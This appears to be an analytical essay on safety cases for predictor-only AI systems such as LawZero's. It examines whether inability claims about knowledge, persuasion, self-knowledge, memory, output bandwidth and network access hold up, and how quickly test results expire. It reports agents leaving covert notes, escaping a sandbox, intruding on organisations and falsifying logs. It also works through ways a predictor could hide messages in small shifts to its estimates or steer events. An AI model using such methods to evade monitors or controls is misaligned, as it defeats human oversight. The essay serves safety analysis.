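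A predictor can steer events if it can tell which of two answers would help its goal, even if it can't tell by how much. Suppose it gets this right only 60% of the time. Over 1,000 separate forecasts, it would push about 600 events toward its goal and 400 away from it, a net gain of about 200. To argue inability, testers therefore have to show that the predictor's judgement is close to chance, not just worse than an expert's. A test of 100 questions would barely be enough to detect 60% accuracy, because a coin would get between 40 and 60 of them right about 96% of the time.

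Of the four claims, this one probably has the best evidence for current systems, but that evidence is about a year old and shows a weakness rather than an inability. If LawZero's design worked, this weakness would also be the first to disappear, because the training includes forecasting the effects of answers.

### "It cannot persuade"

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

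The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had picked the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. When effects were estimated separately for each of 275 human persuaders, none did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

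To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed. Its advantage over the debaters, who by then had been practising against the AI, fell from 4.1 points to zero. Without the limit, the AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

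This doesn't quite fit the idea that persuasion grows with predictive accuracy. The AI systems seem to have won by supplying a lot of information quickly, not by forecasting each listener's reaction. Scale still matters, because a model has to learn many arguments before it can supply them, and according to the study, early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average.

A predictor that outputs only a probability can't make 37 claims, so it lacks what made the AI systems persuasive. The claim that a predictor cannot persuade therefore still holds for this kind, except that people may trust a number from a system with a good record.

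This argument holds only while the predictor doesn't write. Bengio and colleagues say that a Predictor close to its training target would keep enough information to reproduce ordinary next-word prediction. Ordinary code could then write text by getting from it the probability of each possible next word, picking one and repeating. The Predictor can also explain an answer by returning the statements that support it, and a long list of such statements closely resembles the format that worked so well in the experiments. Limiting the length would help, but the length-limited AI still matched the coached debaters.

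A predictor can also improve someone else's writing by rating drafts. Suppose drafts of a message differ in how far they shift opinion, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the predictor's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-rated of 20 drafts adds an average of 0.5 × 3 × 1.87 = 2.8 points. That is more than half of the AI systems' lead over the elite debaters, and a more accurate predictor would add more.

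These results don't show that AI can talk an auditor or a minister into a bad decision. The participants were online volunteers, and the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was smaller among those who knew more about the issue. The AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. That decline matters for elections, but an official who approves something the same afternoon needs to stay persuaded for only a few hours.

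### "It does not know its own situation"

To use its answers to pursue a goal, a predictor has to understand how they affect the world. There is less evidence about this kind of self-knowledge than about forecasting or persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges, and one OpenAI model became ten times as likely during training to show awareness of being tested. Both models are assistants, so these results don't establish how well a model that only makes predictions would do.

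Training for accuracy rewards some knowledge of how forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose a predictor trains on the records of 1,000 banks for which an earlier version of it published forecasts. The earlier version gave half of the banks a 50% chance of failure, and half of those failed. It gave the rest a 90% chance, and depositors panicked, so nine in ten failed. If the new predictor ignores the published forecasts, its best estimate for every bank is 70%, and its average logarithmic penalty is 0.61. If it takes them into account, the penalty falls to 0.51. The new predictor can therefore learn what effect its predecessor's forecasts had without being rewarded for making banks fail. LawZero's rules allow developers to use such records in a later training run.

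LawZero's design also includes self-reference from the start. Bengio and colleagues build the set of possible queries in layers. The lowest layer contains ordinary statements about the world, and each higher layer adds statements about the numbers the system would release for queries from the layer below. The Predictor can therefore receive questions about its own answers, including its answers to other such questions.

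However, knowing about a system is different from knowing that one is that system. A man with amnesia could read his own biography and learn a great deal without realising that it was about him. Similarly, a predictor could forecast the effects of answers from "the Predictor", as it would those of a central bank's announcements, without recognising the answers as its own. An honest predictor doesn't need to recognise them, but one that set out to influence events through its answers would. This might not be hard, because the design has the Predictor forecast the effect of the answer to the query it is processing.

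Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 asking a predictor for forecasts about a world in which it doesn't exist. This may reduce the predictor's influence, but it doesn't remove the self-knowledge, because the predictor has to identify which events it affected to work out what would have happened without it.

AI systems may underestimate their own abilities. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, within the year. A predictor that underestimated itself might miss opportunities to use its influence. But these forecasts were about the whole field, and a predictor could be wrong about next year's AI and still know quite well what its users do with its answers today.

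This claim looks doubtful but not refuted for a broad predictor in 2026. For LawZero's Predictor, only a narrow version could still be true, namely that it can predict what its answers do but has not connected them with itself.

### Knowing how and doing

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can model deception, persuasion and its own effects without using any of them, just as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without being a burglar. They say that even a perfectly honest posterior may contain models of malicious agents. In their design, the scaffold takes any actions in the world, so the Predictor uses its abilities only to answer questions.

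Knowing how to do something is also different from being able to do it. A predictor that can predict how a virus spreads still can't grow one, and someone else would have to do the work for any harm that requires a laboratory. This limit protects against the predictor itself more than against a user who already has a laboratory. It protects very little on the guardrail route, where the predictor contributes to harm only by outputting a low number, because a predictor that can identify a dangerous action needs no further skill to approve it.

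The claim that an accurate predictor would only answer honestly also needs qualifying. Training penalises false answers, but a few of them hardly affect the average penalty. Suppose a predictor answers a million queries and assigns a probability of 0.5% instead of 50% to each of ten harmful events that then happen. Its penalty on each of the ten rises from 0.69 to 5.30, but its average penalty rises by less than 0.00005, which a developer could easily miss. Bengio and colleagues argue that training rarely produces such a pattern. If so, that supports the no-goals argument but does not strengthen the inability argument.

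### Narrow predictors

The four claims hold up much better for a narrow predictor. A weather model trains on temperature, pressure and wind. It has no information about the people who read its forecasts, no way to write to them and no data about itself. More computing power improves its storm forecasts but doesn't give it any of the abilities it lacks. Bengio and colleagues list restricting a system's knowledge to one field as one way to make AI safer.

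The safety of such a model depends on what its training data contains, not on how narrow its field sounds. A model that forecasts only bank failures sounds narrow, but if its training records include its own published forecasts, it can learn how they affect depositors, as in the example above. A model trained only on toxic molecules may contain no information about people and still contain the knowledge a poisoner needs. It would be unable to persuade anyone, but that would not protect against a malicious user, who needs only the knowledge.

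Narrowness also limits how useful a predictor is. A guardrail for a self-driving car might need information only about roads, vehicles and pedestrians. The company's guardrail has to assess payments, software and laboratory supplies, which requires information about how people commit fraud or misuse chemicals. The forecasters that won places in the Metaculus Cup are not narrow either, because their developers built them on general language models.

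### Gradual and sudden loss

Developers have more time to respond if an inability claim weakens gradually. The number of AI systems that outperform superforecasters can jump even if each system improves gradually. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only one AI entry had ranked above superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard until shortly before July 2026, and then 17 did. Many developers use similar language models, so their systems may have been improving steadily and passed the superforecasters at about the same time.

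Other results are mixed on how much warning developers get. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but those figures gave little reason to expect that an AI would win a major tournament about 14 months later. The tournament was a different contest, which partly explains the surprise. By February 2026 the trend was clearer, and Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its general community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027.

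The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually, though this is informed opinion rather than a measurement. They considered and rejected the possibility of a sudden jump, for which the ability was a good candidate because the AI systems seemed to have misunderstood one concept.

A whole task can also seem to become possible suddenly when the predictor improves gradually at each step. In the attack from the previous section, a program asks the predictor to pick the right command ten times in a row. If the predictor picks correctly 70% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 3% of attempts. At 80% it succeeds in 11%, at 90% in 35% and at 95% in 60%. A developer who tested only the complete attack would see almost no successes and then a steep rise, but could have anticipated the rise by testing single steps.

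The clearest evidence of a sudden change comes from the persuasion experiments, where removing the limits on message length and speed made the AI 4.2 points more persuasive without further training. An operator could make the same change in an afternoon. A predictor's self-knowledge might increase just as fast if it lacked only one piece of information and someone added that to its input, but there is no comparable experiment for this.

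| Claim | Standing for a broad predictor in 2026 | What weakens it gradually | What could end it suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge | False, except for particular secrets | More data and training | A search tool, or a leaked secret |
| It cannot foresee what its answers will cause | Weakness likely, inability unproven | Better conditional and causal forecasting | Training on the effects of earlier answers |
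| It cannot persuade | False if it writes, mostly true of a bare number | More knowledge, better ratings of drafts | Permission to write long explanations |
| It does not know its own situation | Doubtful | Records of its predecessors' answers | An input that shows it where its answers go |

Developers may be able to get a warning of the gradual changes from other people's systems. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters built on top of them. If a developer claims in a safety case that a plain predictor can't do something, and the best specialised system can already do it, the claim may become false in about six months.

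## Limits from architecture and access, and how they are lost

Some inability claims rest on a predictor's design and connections instead of its test scores. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which cannot process audio. This follows from the model's architecture and training data, so nobody has to test it. Better forecasting doesn't weaken a claim of this kind, and a predictor can't fake the limit by failing on purpose, since features such as its number of layers don't depend on its goals. But the claim is true only of a particular arrangement of model and code, which an operator can often change without retraining.

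A bare predictor like LawZero's has four limits from its architecture and access. It does a fixed amount of computation per answer, keeps no memory between queries, outputs only a number, and has no tools or network connection. These limits also make the predictor less useful, so operators have a reason to remove them.

### Reasoning in a single pass

A language model processes a query in a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer below, and the last layer gives the answer. A layer does thousands of calculations in parallel, but none can use another's result until the next layer. If a problem needs 150 steps that each depend on the one before, and each layer performs one step, a 100-layer model can't finish in a single pass. A longer query doesn't help, because it adds parallel calculations but no layers.

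Writing out its working removes this cap for a model, because each word it writes becomes input for another pass through every layer. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 words before answering can perform up to 100,000 steps in a row.

However, a network limited to a fixed number of steps can sometimes solve a problem that would take more steps to work through in order. Suppose a query lists 200 people and the person to whom each of them hands any parcel they receive, and the task is to find who holds a parcel after 150 handovers. Following the parcel one handover at a time takes 150 steps. But the network could first work out where a parcel goes after two handovers, for all 200 starting points at once. Combining those results gives where it goes after four handovers, then eight, and so on, so eight steps are enough for any number of handovers up to 255.

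An engineer can therefore know exactly how many layers a network has and still not know what it is unable to do. They would also have to prove that the harmful task has no shortcut, and mathematicians can rarely prove that for any task. Training can also store conclusions in advance, much as someone who knows the times tables doesn't need to add up seven eights. If someone has tampered with the training data to favour one supplier, the network can favour that supplier without computing a reason during the query. The cap mainly makes it harder to devise a long new plan during a query.

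In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt measured what models can do under this cap by having them answer maths problems immediately, without chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before it answers. By his estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a demanding American school competition about three and a half minutes, and this figure had been doubling about every nine months. Three more doublings would bring it to 28 minutes. The human times are the model's own estimates, so the trend is probably more reliable than the level. The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from extra layers and how much from better shortcuts or stored knowledge.

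LawZero plans to give up the cap. Bengio and colleagues compare a single pass to fast, intuitive thinking, which can be incoherent and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. They add a second network, the Explainer, which proposes sets of statements relevant to the query, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and the system averages over several sets to reach its answer. The Explainer is meant to improve the Predictor's answers, much as a good proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture than a hunch would.

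Written reasoning has a safety benefit too, because people can read it. Balesni and colleagues expect scheming to be much easier to detect in systems that can reason only in human-readable language. But they describe models whose text could have a hidden meaning, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs that never appear as statements. Adding an Explainer removes a limit on what the predictor can work out, but gives the developer a better chance of seeing how it does so.

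### No memory between queries

LawZero's Predictor is stateless, meaning its output depends only on the current query and it keeps no writable memory between queries. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe each query as going to a fresh copy, so identical queries get the same answer.

An engineer can easily check whether a predictor keeps information between queries. They can send a query, send 10,000 others, then repeat the first and check whether its two answers match to the last digit. Inspecting the code is better, because the network can't save anything if the code gives it nowhere to write. The comparison takes more care when the Explainer is running, because the Explainer samples statements at random and the same query may get slightly different answers.

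A predictor without memory can't adapt to what it has already done. Suppose a harm requires a company to install program A and then program B, and B would attract suspicion if A were missing. The predictor can give both programs low risk estimates, but it can't make its estimate for B depend on whether A was installed unless the query about B includes that information. It also can't keep count of its past actions, so it can't arrange to misbehave exactly once.

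A stateless predictor can still misbehave on rare occasions. For example, it could underestimate the risk of a payment only if the reference number ends in 0000. That rule would apply to about one payment in 10,000, and following it takes no memory. A standing preference in the network's weights would be enough for the predictor to pursue a goal, although Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this requires a persistent state to keep track of the goal. Statelessness therefore does more to stop a predictor from adjusting a plan than from having one.

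The limit ends when the query contains information about the past, which operators have good reasons to include. A guardrail that checks each payment separately can't detect that 50 small payments to one account add up to a large one, so the company will want to attach a log of recent decisions to each query. Retrieval software, which searches a company's files and adds relevant passages to the query, can have the same effect less visibly, because the files may contain the predictor's earlier answers.

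A log can also carry messages from one query to the next. Suppose the predictor can shift any estimate by 0.01 without anyone noticing. By shifting or not shifting each estimate, it can record one bit, so a log of the last 1,000 estimates could hold a message of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text at eight bits each. The company could reduce this capacity considerably by recording only which actions it permitted.

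Some AI agents have already created a shared memory that nobody intended them to have. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work independently. As early as May 2026, agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the service that installed software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, but the agents wrote new ones in folder names. These agents had tools and a task to complete, so this is weak evidence about what a predictor would do. But an engineer who wants to show that a predictor is stateless should look for any place where one query can leave a trace that a later query might include, not only a component labelled "memory".

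### A single number as output

Researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers, and that a highly intelligent one might be very good at it. They present two designs meant to give helpful answers without manipulating users into releasing the oracle. The counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. The low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only a limited amount of information.

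The counterfactual design shapes the oracle's motives, so it has more in common with the no-goals argument. Restricting the oracle to low-bandwidth output is closer to an inability argument, because even an oracle that wanted to persuade people to release it would struggle to do so in a few bits.

A probability given to two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits, less than one character of ordinary computer text. But a guardrail that gives 10,000 such answers a day can transmit up to about 66,600 bits, enough for about 1,400 words of ordinary text, or around 11,000 words of English if ideally compressed to roughly one bit per character.

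A predictor could use only part of this capacity, because people would notice if its estimates looked random. If it can shift each answer by 0.01 without being noticed, it can send 10,000 bits a day, or about 200 words of uncompressed text. It also needs a reader who knows the code, such as an accomplice, another AI system or the same predictor in a later query.

Developers can set this limit precisely, since ordinary code can round each answer before releasing it. LawZero's design fixes the number of binary digits. At 10,000 answers a day and 16 digits per answer, the guardrail could transmit up to 160,000 bits a day. Releasing only "permit" or "block" would cut this to 10,000 bits. The time an answer takes might also carry information, so a careful developer would release answers after a fixed delay.

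However, a bit count measures how much information a predictor can convey, not how much harm follows from it. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one of the 10,000 actions that agents propose in a day. Picking out that action takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, about the same as two estimates, even if the action installs a million lines of agent-written code.

An explanation carries much more information than an estimate alone. If the Explainer returns 20 statements of 15 words each, its output is about 1,800 characters. Even at one bit per character, that is as much information as 270 two-decimal estimates. But a surprising estimate is hard to check without an explanation, so the operator has to choose between an answer too short to persuade anyone and one that people can examine.

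### No tools and no network

A predictor with no tools can't run code, move money or copy its weights to another computer, and without a network connection it can't look anything up. For a bare predictor, this is about as firm as a safety claim can be, because the surrounding software only compares the predictor's output, a number, with a threshold, and no number would make the software open a connection.

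The claim is much less secure for a system that writes code or controls other software. Balesni and colleagues warn that as systems approach the ability to act autonomously, lack of access becomes hard to use as the basis for an inability argument, because the system could gain access without its operator intending it. "It can't attack the server because it has no network access" then depends on "it can't get network access". That is a claim about ability, so evaluators have to test it, and they face the problems of elicitation and deliberate underperformance that an argument from architecture was supposed to avoid.

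Lu and Bengio describe tests in which AI agents gained access they were not meant to have. OpenAI's agents worked in an isolated environment that still needed to download software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service, reached the public internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In a separate series of tests, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left their machines connected, and the agents gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

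Even small error rates matter if a company sets up a system often enough. Suppose it does so 200 times a year, with a 1% chance each time of leaving a connection open without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one such connection during the year is 87%. A bare predictor couldn't use the connection, because nothing turns its numbers into network traffic, but the same predictor could if it were inside a program that runs commands.

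People can also give a predictor access. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an AI as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety if its aims conflict with its users' aims. This is more worrying for an oracle that writes than for one that returns a number. But an operator may connect a predictor to a search tool without any persuasion, because the tool would improve its forecasts.

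### From predictor to agent

An operator can remove all four limits at once by putting the predictor in a loop, as in the earlier example of a program that used one to rank commands for an attack. Suppose the program is meant to keep a website running. In each round, the program or a cheaper language model lists 20 possible next actions, and the predictor estimates how likely an expert trying to keep the site running would be to take each one. The program carries out the top-ranked action and adds the result to the next query.

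In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave this kind of loop as an example of how a user could turn their system into an agent, intentionally or by accident. They added that feeding in new observations could also give the system situational awareness. The table shows what happens to the four limits after 50 rounds, for a network with 100 layers that writes no intermediate steps.

| Limit | One query to a bare predictor | Fifty rounds of the loop |
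|---|---|---|
| Steps in a row | 100 | 5,000 |
| Memory | None | A record of every earlier action and its result |
| Information from the predictor | Up to 6.66 bits | 216 bits of choices |
| Tools and network | None | Whatever the program can use |

The third row shows how little information an agent needs from its predictor. Choosing one of 20 actions takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, so 50 choices take 216 bits. That fits in 33 probabilities given to two decimal places. The actions can be much longer, because the program or the cheaper model writes them.

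The loop can be dangerous even if the predictor has no hidden goal. An expert whose only aim was to keep a website running might cancel a scheduled shutdown. An accurate predictor would rate that action as likely, and the program would carry it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their 2025 paper. If people ask for plans, choosing the most probable ones could resemble maximising a reward, and dangerous intermediate goals could return even though nobody trained the system with a reward.

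Operators also have commercial reasons to build the loop. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act, because agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. They can also become more intelligent by choosing their own actions, such as which data to collect or which calculation to run next. These are incentives, so laws or liability could change the outcome, and some customers may pay for a guardrail because it doesn't act. But even LawZero doesn't intend to stop at prediction. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he wants an AI that is "memoryless and state-less", and he hopes to use it as a foundation for designing safe agents.

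Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. They leave the safety of such agents to future work. They also leave open whether the guarantees would hold if several Predictors interacted.

### Agency in code that people can audit

LawZero replies that any agency the system needs would sit in the scaffold, where people can audit it. In Lu and Bengio's arrangement, the scaffold receives the goal, plans, and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor serves as the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues extend the requirement for explicit, audited criteria to every choice made outside the Predictor.

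In the website example, the goal is a line of text in a program. This makes the system easier to oversee than ordinary AI agents, whose goals may be spread across billions of weights. An auditor can read the goal, check which tools the program may use and limit the number of rounds. If the company no longer wants an agent, an engineer can delete the loop.

But an auditor who reads the program learns only that it carries out the top-ranked action, not why the predictor ranked that action first. A hidden goal could affect the ranking without changing the code, and changing one of the 50 choices might be enough. The audit therefore protects against goals in the scaffold, but the no-goals argument is still needed for the predictor. The scaffold may not be fully readable either, because Bengio and colleagues allow it to call an untrusted agentic model, with the Predictor as a guardrail.

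An audit also depends on people understanding what they find. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team saw some of the agents' unauthorised messages in May but did not recognise the wider risk, and the full investigation began only in July. The agents had also developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. Lu and Bengio suggest monitoring agents through a one-way channel that the agents can't write to, which should make such records harder to falsify.

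The reply is weakest when someone else writes the scaffold. A customer could build a loop that LawZero never sees, and a thief who had the weights could leave out the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a guardrail should check both questions and answers for unacceptable risk. That might stop a user who asks how to attack a hospital's computers, but it would be less likely to stop a loop that sends 1,000 questions about individual commands, each ordinary on its own. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough to prevent such uses, and that regulation, legal incentives and international treaties are also necessary.

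A developer can still use these limits in a safety case, but mostly not as evidence of inability. Withholding logs, rounding the output and blocking network access are restrictions, so safety that depends on them is a form of control, and the developer has to show that they will stay in place. The number of layers, by contrast, is part of the predictor itself, but it limits only a single pass, so anyone who can run the predictor repeatedly can get around it.

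## How long a test result stays valid

An operator can invalidate an inability claim in an afternoon by connecting a predictor to a search tool or putting it in a loop. Even without such a change, a test result goes out of date, at one rate for the tested weights and another for the models that replace them. If the weights stay fixed, a predictor becomes more dangerous only when people find better ways to bring out its abilities, more people gain access to it, or its surroundings change. A retrained or larger successor can become more dangerous in the same ways, and it also gains ability from training.

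### If the weights stay the same

A model whose weights are fixed can't gain new skills, but people can discover skills it already had. Barnett and Thiergart report that better supporting code greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on software weaknesses, to 100% when the model could make several attempts. A claim that a fixed model lacks a skill might therefore hold for years or fail next week, so a developer has to keep repeating the tests with the newest techniques.

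Changes in a predictor's surroundings are easier to foresee. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre puts the lag between the best AI models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, at four to six months. A predictor that can rate attack commands but not invent them would fail a hacking test on its own, but six months later a user might be able to pair it with a free agent that invents them. A guardrail's test result becomes outdated in a similar way, because the agents it checks get better at producing harmful plans.

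Developers can also change a model's weights without changing its name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. An inability claim based on the older version would have been out of date, even though the name was the same. A safety case should therefore identify the exact weights it covers.

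### An expiry date for a line of models

Ability in a line of successive models often grows by a roughly constant factor per month, which allows a simple estimate:

time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ (elicitation factor × measured level)).

Multiplying the measured level by the elicitation factor allows for ability that the test missed. Dividing the danger level by this product gives the number of times greater that ability must become before harm is possible. The logarithm converts this number into doublings. The result is the margin of safety expressed as time.

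METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a convenient measure to apply this to. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. Suppose the danger level is 160 hours, or four working weeks, which is only an illustration because nobody has shown that catastrophe becomes possible at any particular task length. With an elicitation factor of 2, the model's real level is 24 hours, and the danger level is about 6.7 times that, or 2.7 doublings away.

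The table gives the time left for three doubling times that researchers have estimated. It also shows how the time left changes if the elicitation factor is 7 or the measured level is 40 hours.

| Doubling time | 12 hours measured, factor 2 | 12 hours measured, factor 7 | 40 hours measured, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8 months | 2.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 3.7 months | 4 months |
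| 7 months | 19 months | 6.5 months | 7 months |

A factor of 7 is plausible, since AISI got about that much improvement on cyber tasks from a larger token budget alone. METR got almost no improvement from a larger budget on software tasks, so the right factor depends on how large a budget the original test allowed.

Claude Opus 4.6 itself has fixed weights, and even with a factor of 7, its level would be 84 hours, well short of 160. The claim would fail for this model only if somebody got about 13 times more out of it than METR did. So a single test could support a claim about the tested model indefinitely, but a claim about its successors for less than three months.

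The 12-hour estimate is also very imprecise. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time and an elicitation factor of 2, the time left is 16 months at the bottom of that interval and about one month at the top. A cautious developer would use the upper end, and so would have to test again within about a month.

### How fast task lengths have grown

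METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days for the period since 2023.

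AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber tasks has fallen too. AISI measures the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and in November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result didn't depend heavily on any single model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

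METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier figures well. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, and seven months of growth from 12 hours at a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours. If the measured level is 40 hours, the elicitation factor is 2 and the newer doubling time holds, the 160-hour claim expires in 3.6 months.

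Some of this growth could be an artefact of the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But this uneven difficulty doesn't explain the recent speed. By Lee's figures, the best models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months, mostly in the range where difficulty rises slowly. They then went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months, even though difficulty rises faster in that range.

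A more serious objection is that tidy test tasks don't resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than METR's data, and slower growth. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support his claim about task lengths. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on this work was around three hours rather than forty.

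The same figures are less reassuring about growth. The agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate roughly doubled in seven months, and probably more than doubled. Naam's claim of slow growth concerns tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, where growth may well be slower. But for a safety case, a 35% success rate on a dangerous task is already too high.

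Growth could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation, published in November 2026. It found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. If growth in task lengths sped up by the same factor, the 11 months in the table would shrink to about 6. The 3.6-month doubling time suggests that this growth has not sped up nearly that much, at least among the models METR included.

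Between July and October 2026, Anthropic also completed training runs for three models that it had not released when METR reported. A successor can make an earlier test result out of date as soon as the developer trains it, even before customers get it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with bad goals could cause harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally, so a test just before release may come too late.

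### What a predictor's trend would measure

METR measures time horizons for agents that use tools to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the figures vary greatly between fields, and expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. No such series exists for predictors, and it isn't obvious what unit one would use, because answering a question with a probability isn't a long or a short task.

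For a guardrail, one candidate measure is how much auditing a false risk estimate survives. Suppose a safety team fine-tunes a copy of its predictor to mislead auditors, and half of the copy's false estimates survive 10 minutes of checking. The team sets the danger level at three hours because the company's auditors never spend longer than that on one estimate. An elicitation factor of 2 raises the 10 minutes to 20, so the survival time can grow 180 ÷ 20 = 9 times, or 3.2 doublings, before it reaches the danger level.

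The team can't turn this into months, because nobody knows how long a doubling takes. The four-month figure from agents would give about 13 months, and Greenblatt's nine-month figure for maths problems that models answer without written working would give more than two years. Neither figure has much to do with misleading auditors, though the maths one may seem closer to what a predictor does in a single pass. To get its own rate, the team would have to run the same test on at least two or three generations of its predictor.

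Some evidence suggests that models' judgement lags behind skills that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task much closer to a predictor's work than writing software. These results show where models stood in November 2026 but not how quickly they were improving. A guardrail may not share this weakness, because its developer can grade many of its forecasts against events.

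### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can show a system's limit only if it includes tasks the system fails. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The model had solved too many of the longest tasks, a problem researchers call saturation.

AISI had the same problem. Only six of the tasks in its main cyber set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If the six were a random sample of tasks this long, we could be 95% confident that the model can do at least 61% of such tasks, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. But the result doesn't set an upper limit on the model's ability, so we can't tell whether it would fail at tasks that take an expert 20 hours or 200.

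A saturated test can't support an inability claim, because the claim requires an upper limit on the model's ability and the test gives only a lower limit. When the measured level is "16 hours or more", the expiry formula gives only the maximum time left. With a danger level of 160 hours, an elicitation factor of 2 and a four-month doubling time, that maximum is about nine months, and the actual time left could already be zero.

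When a model saturates a test, the developer loses evidence that the model is safe, but the result doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A model that aces a biology quiz may still be unable to help anyone make a weapon. The developer may be tempted to keep citing the last result from before the test saturated.

Evaluators can keep an old test usable by making it artificially harder. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber set so that it can compare them over time. It says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. This is a sensible way to measure a trend, but it understates what each model can do. A developer could reasonably use the doubling time from such a series, but should not use the measured capability level in a safety case.

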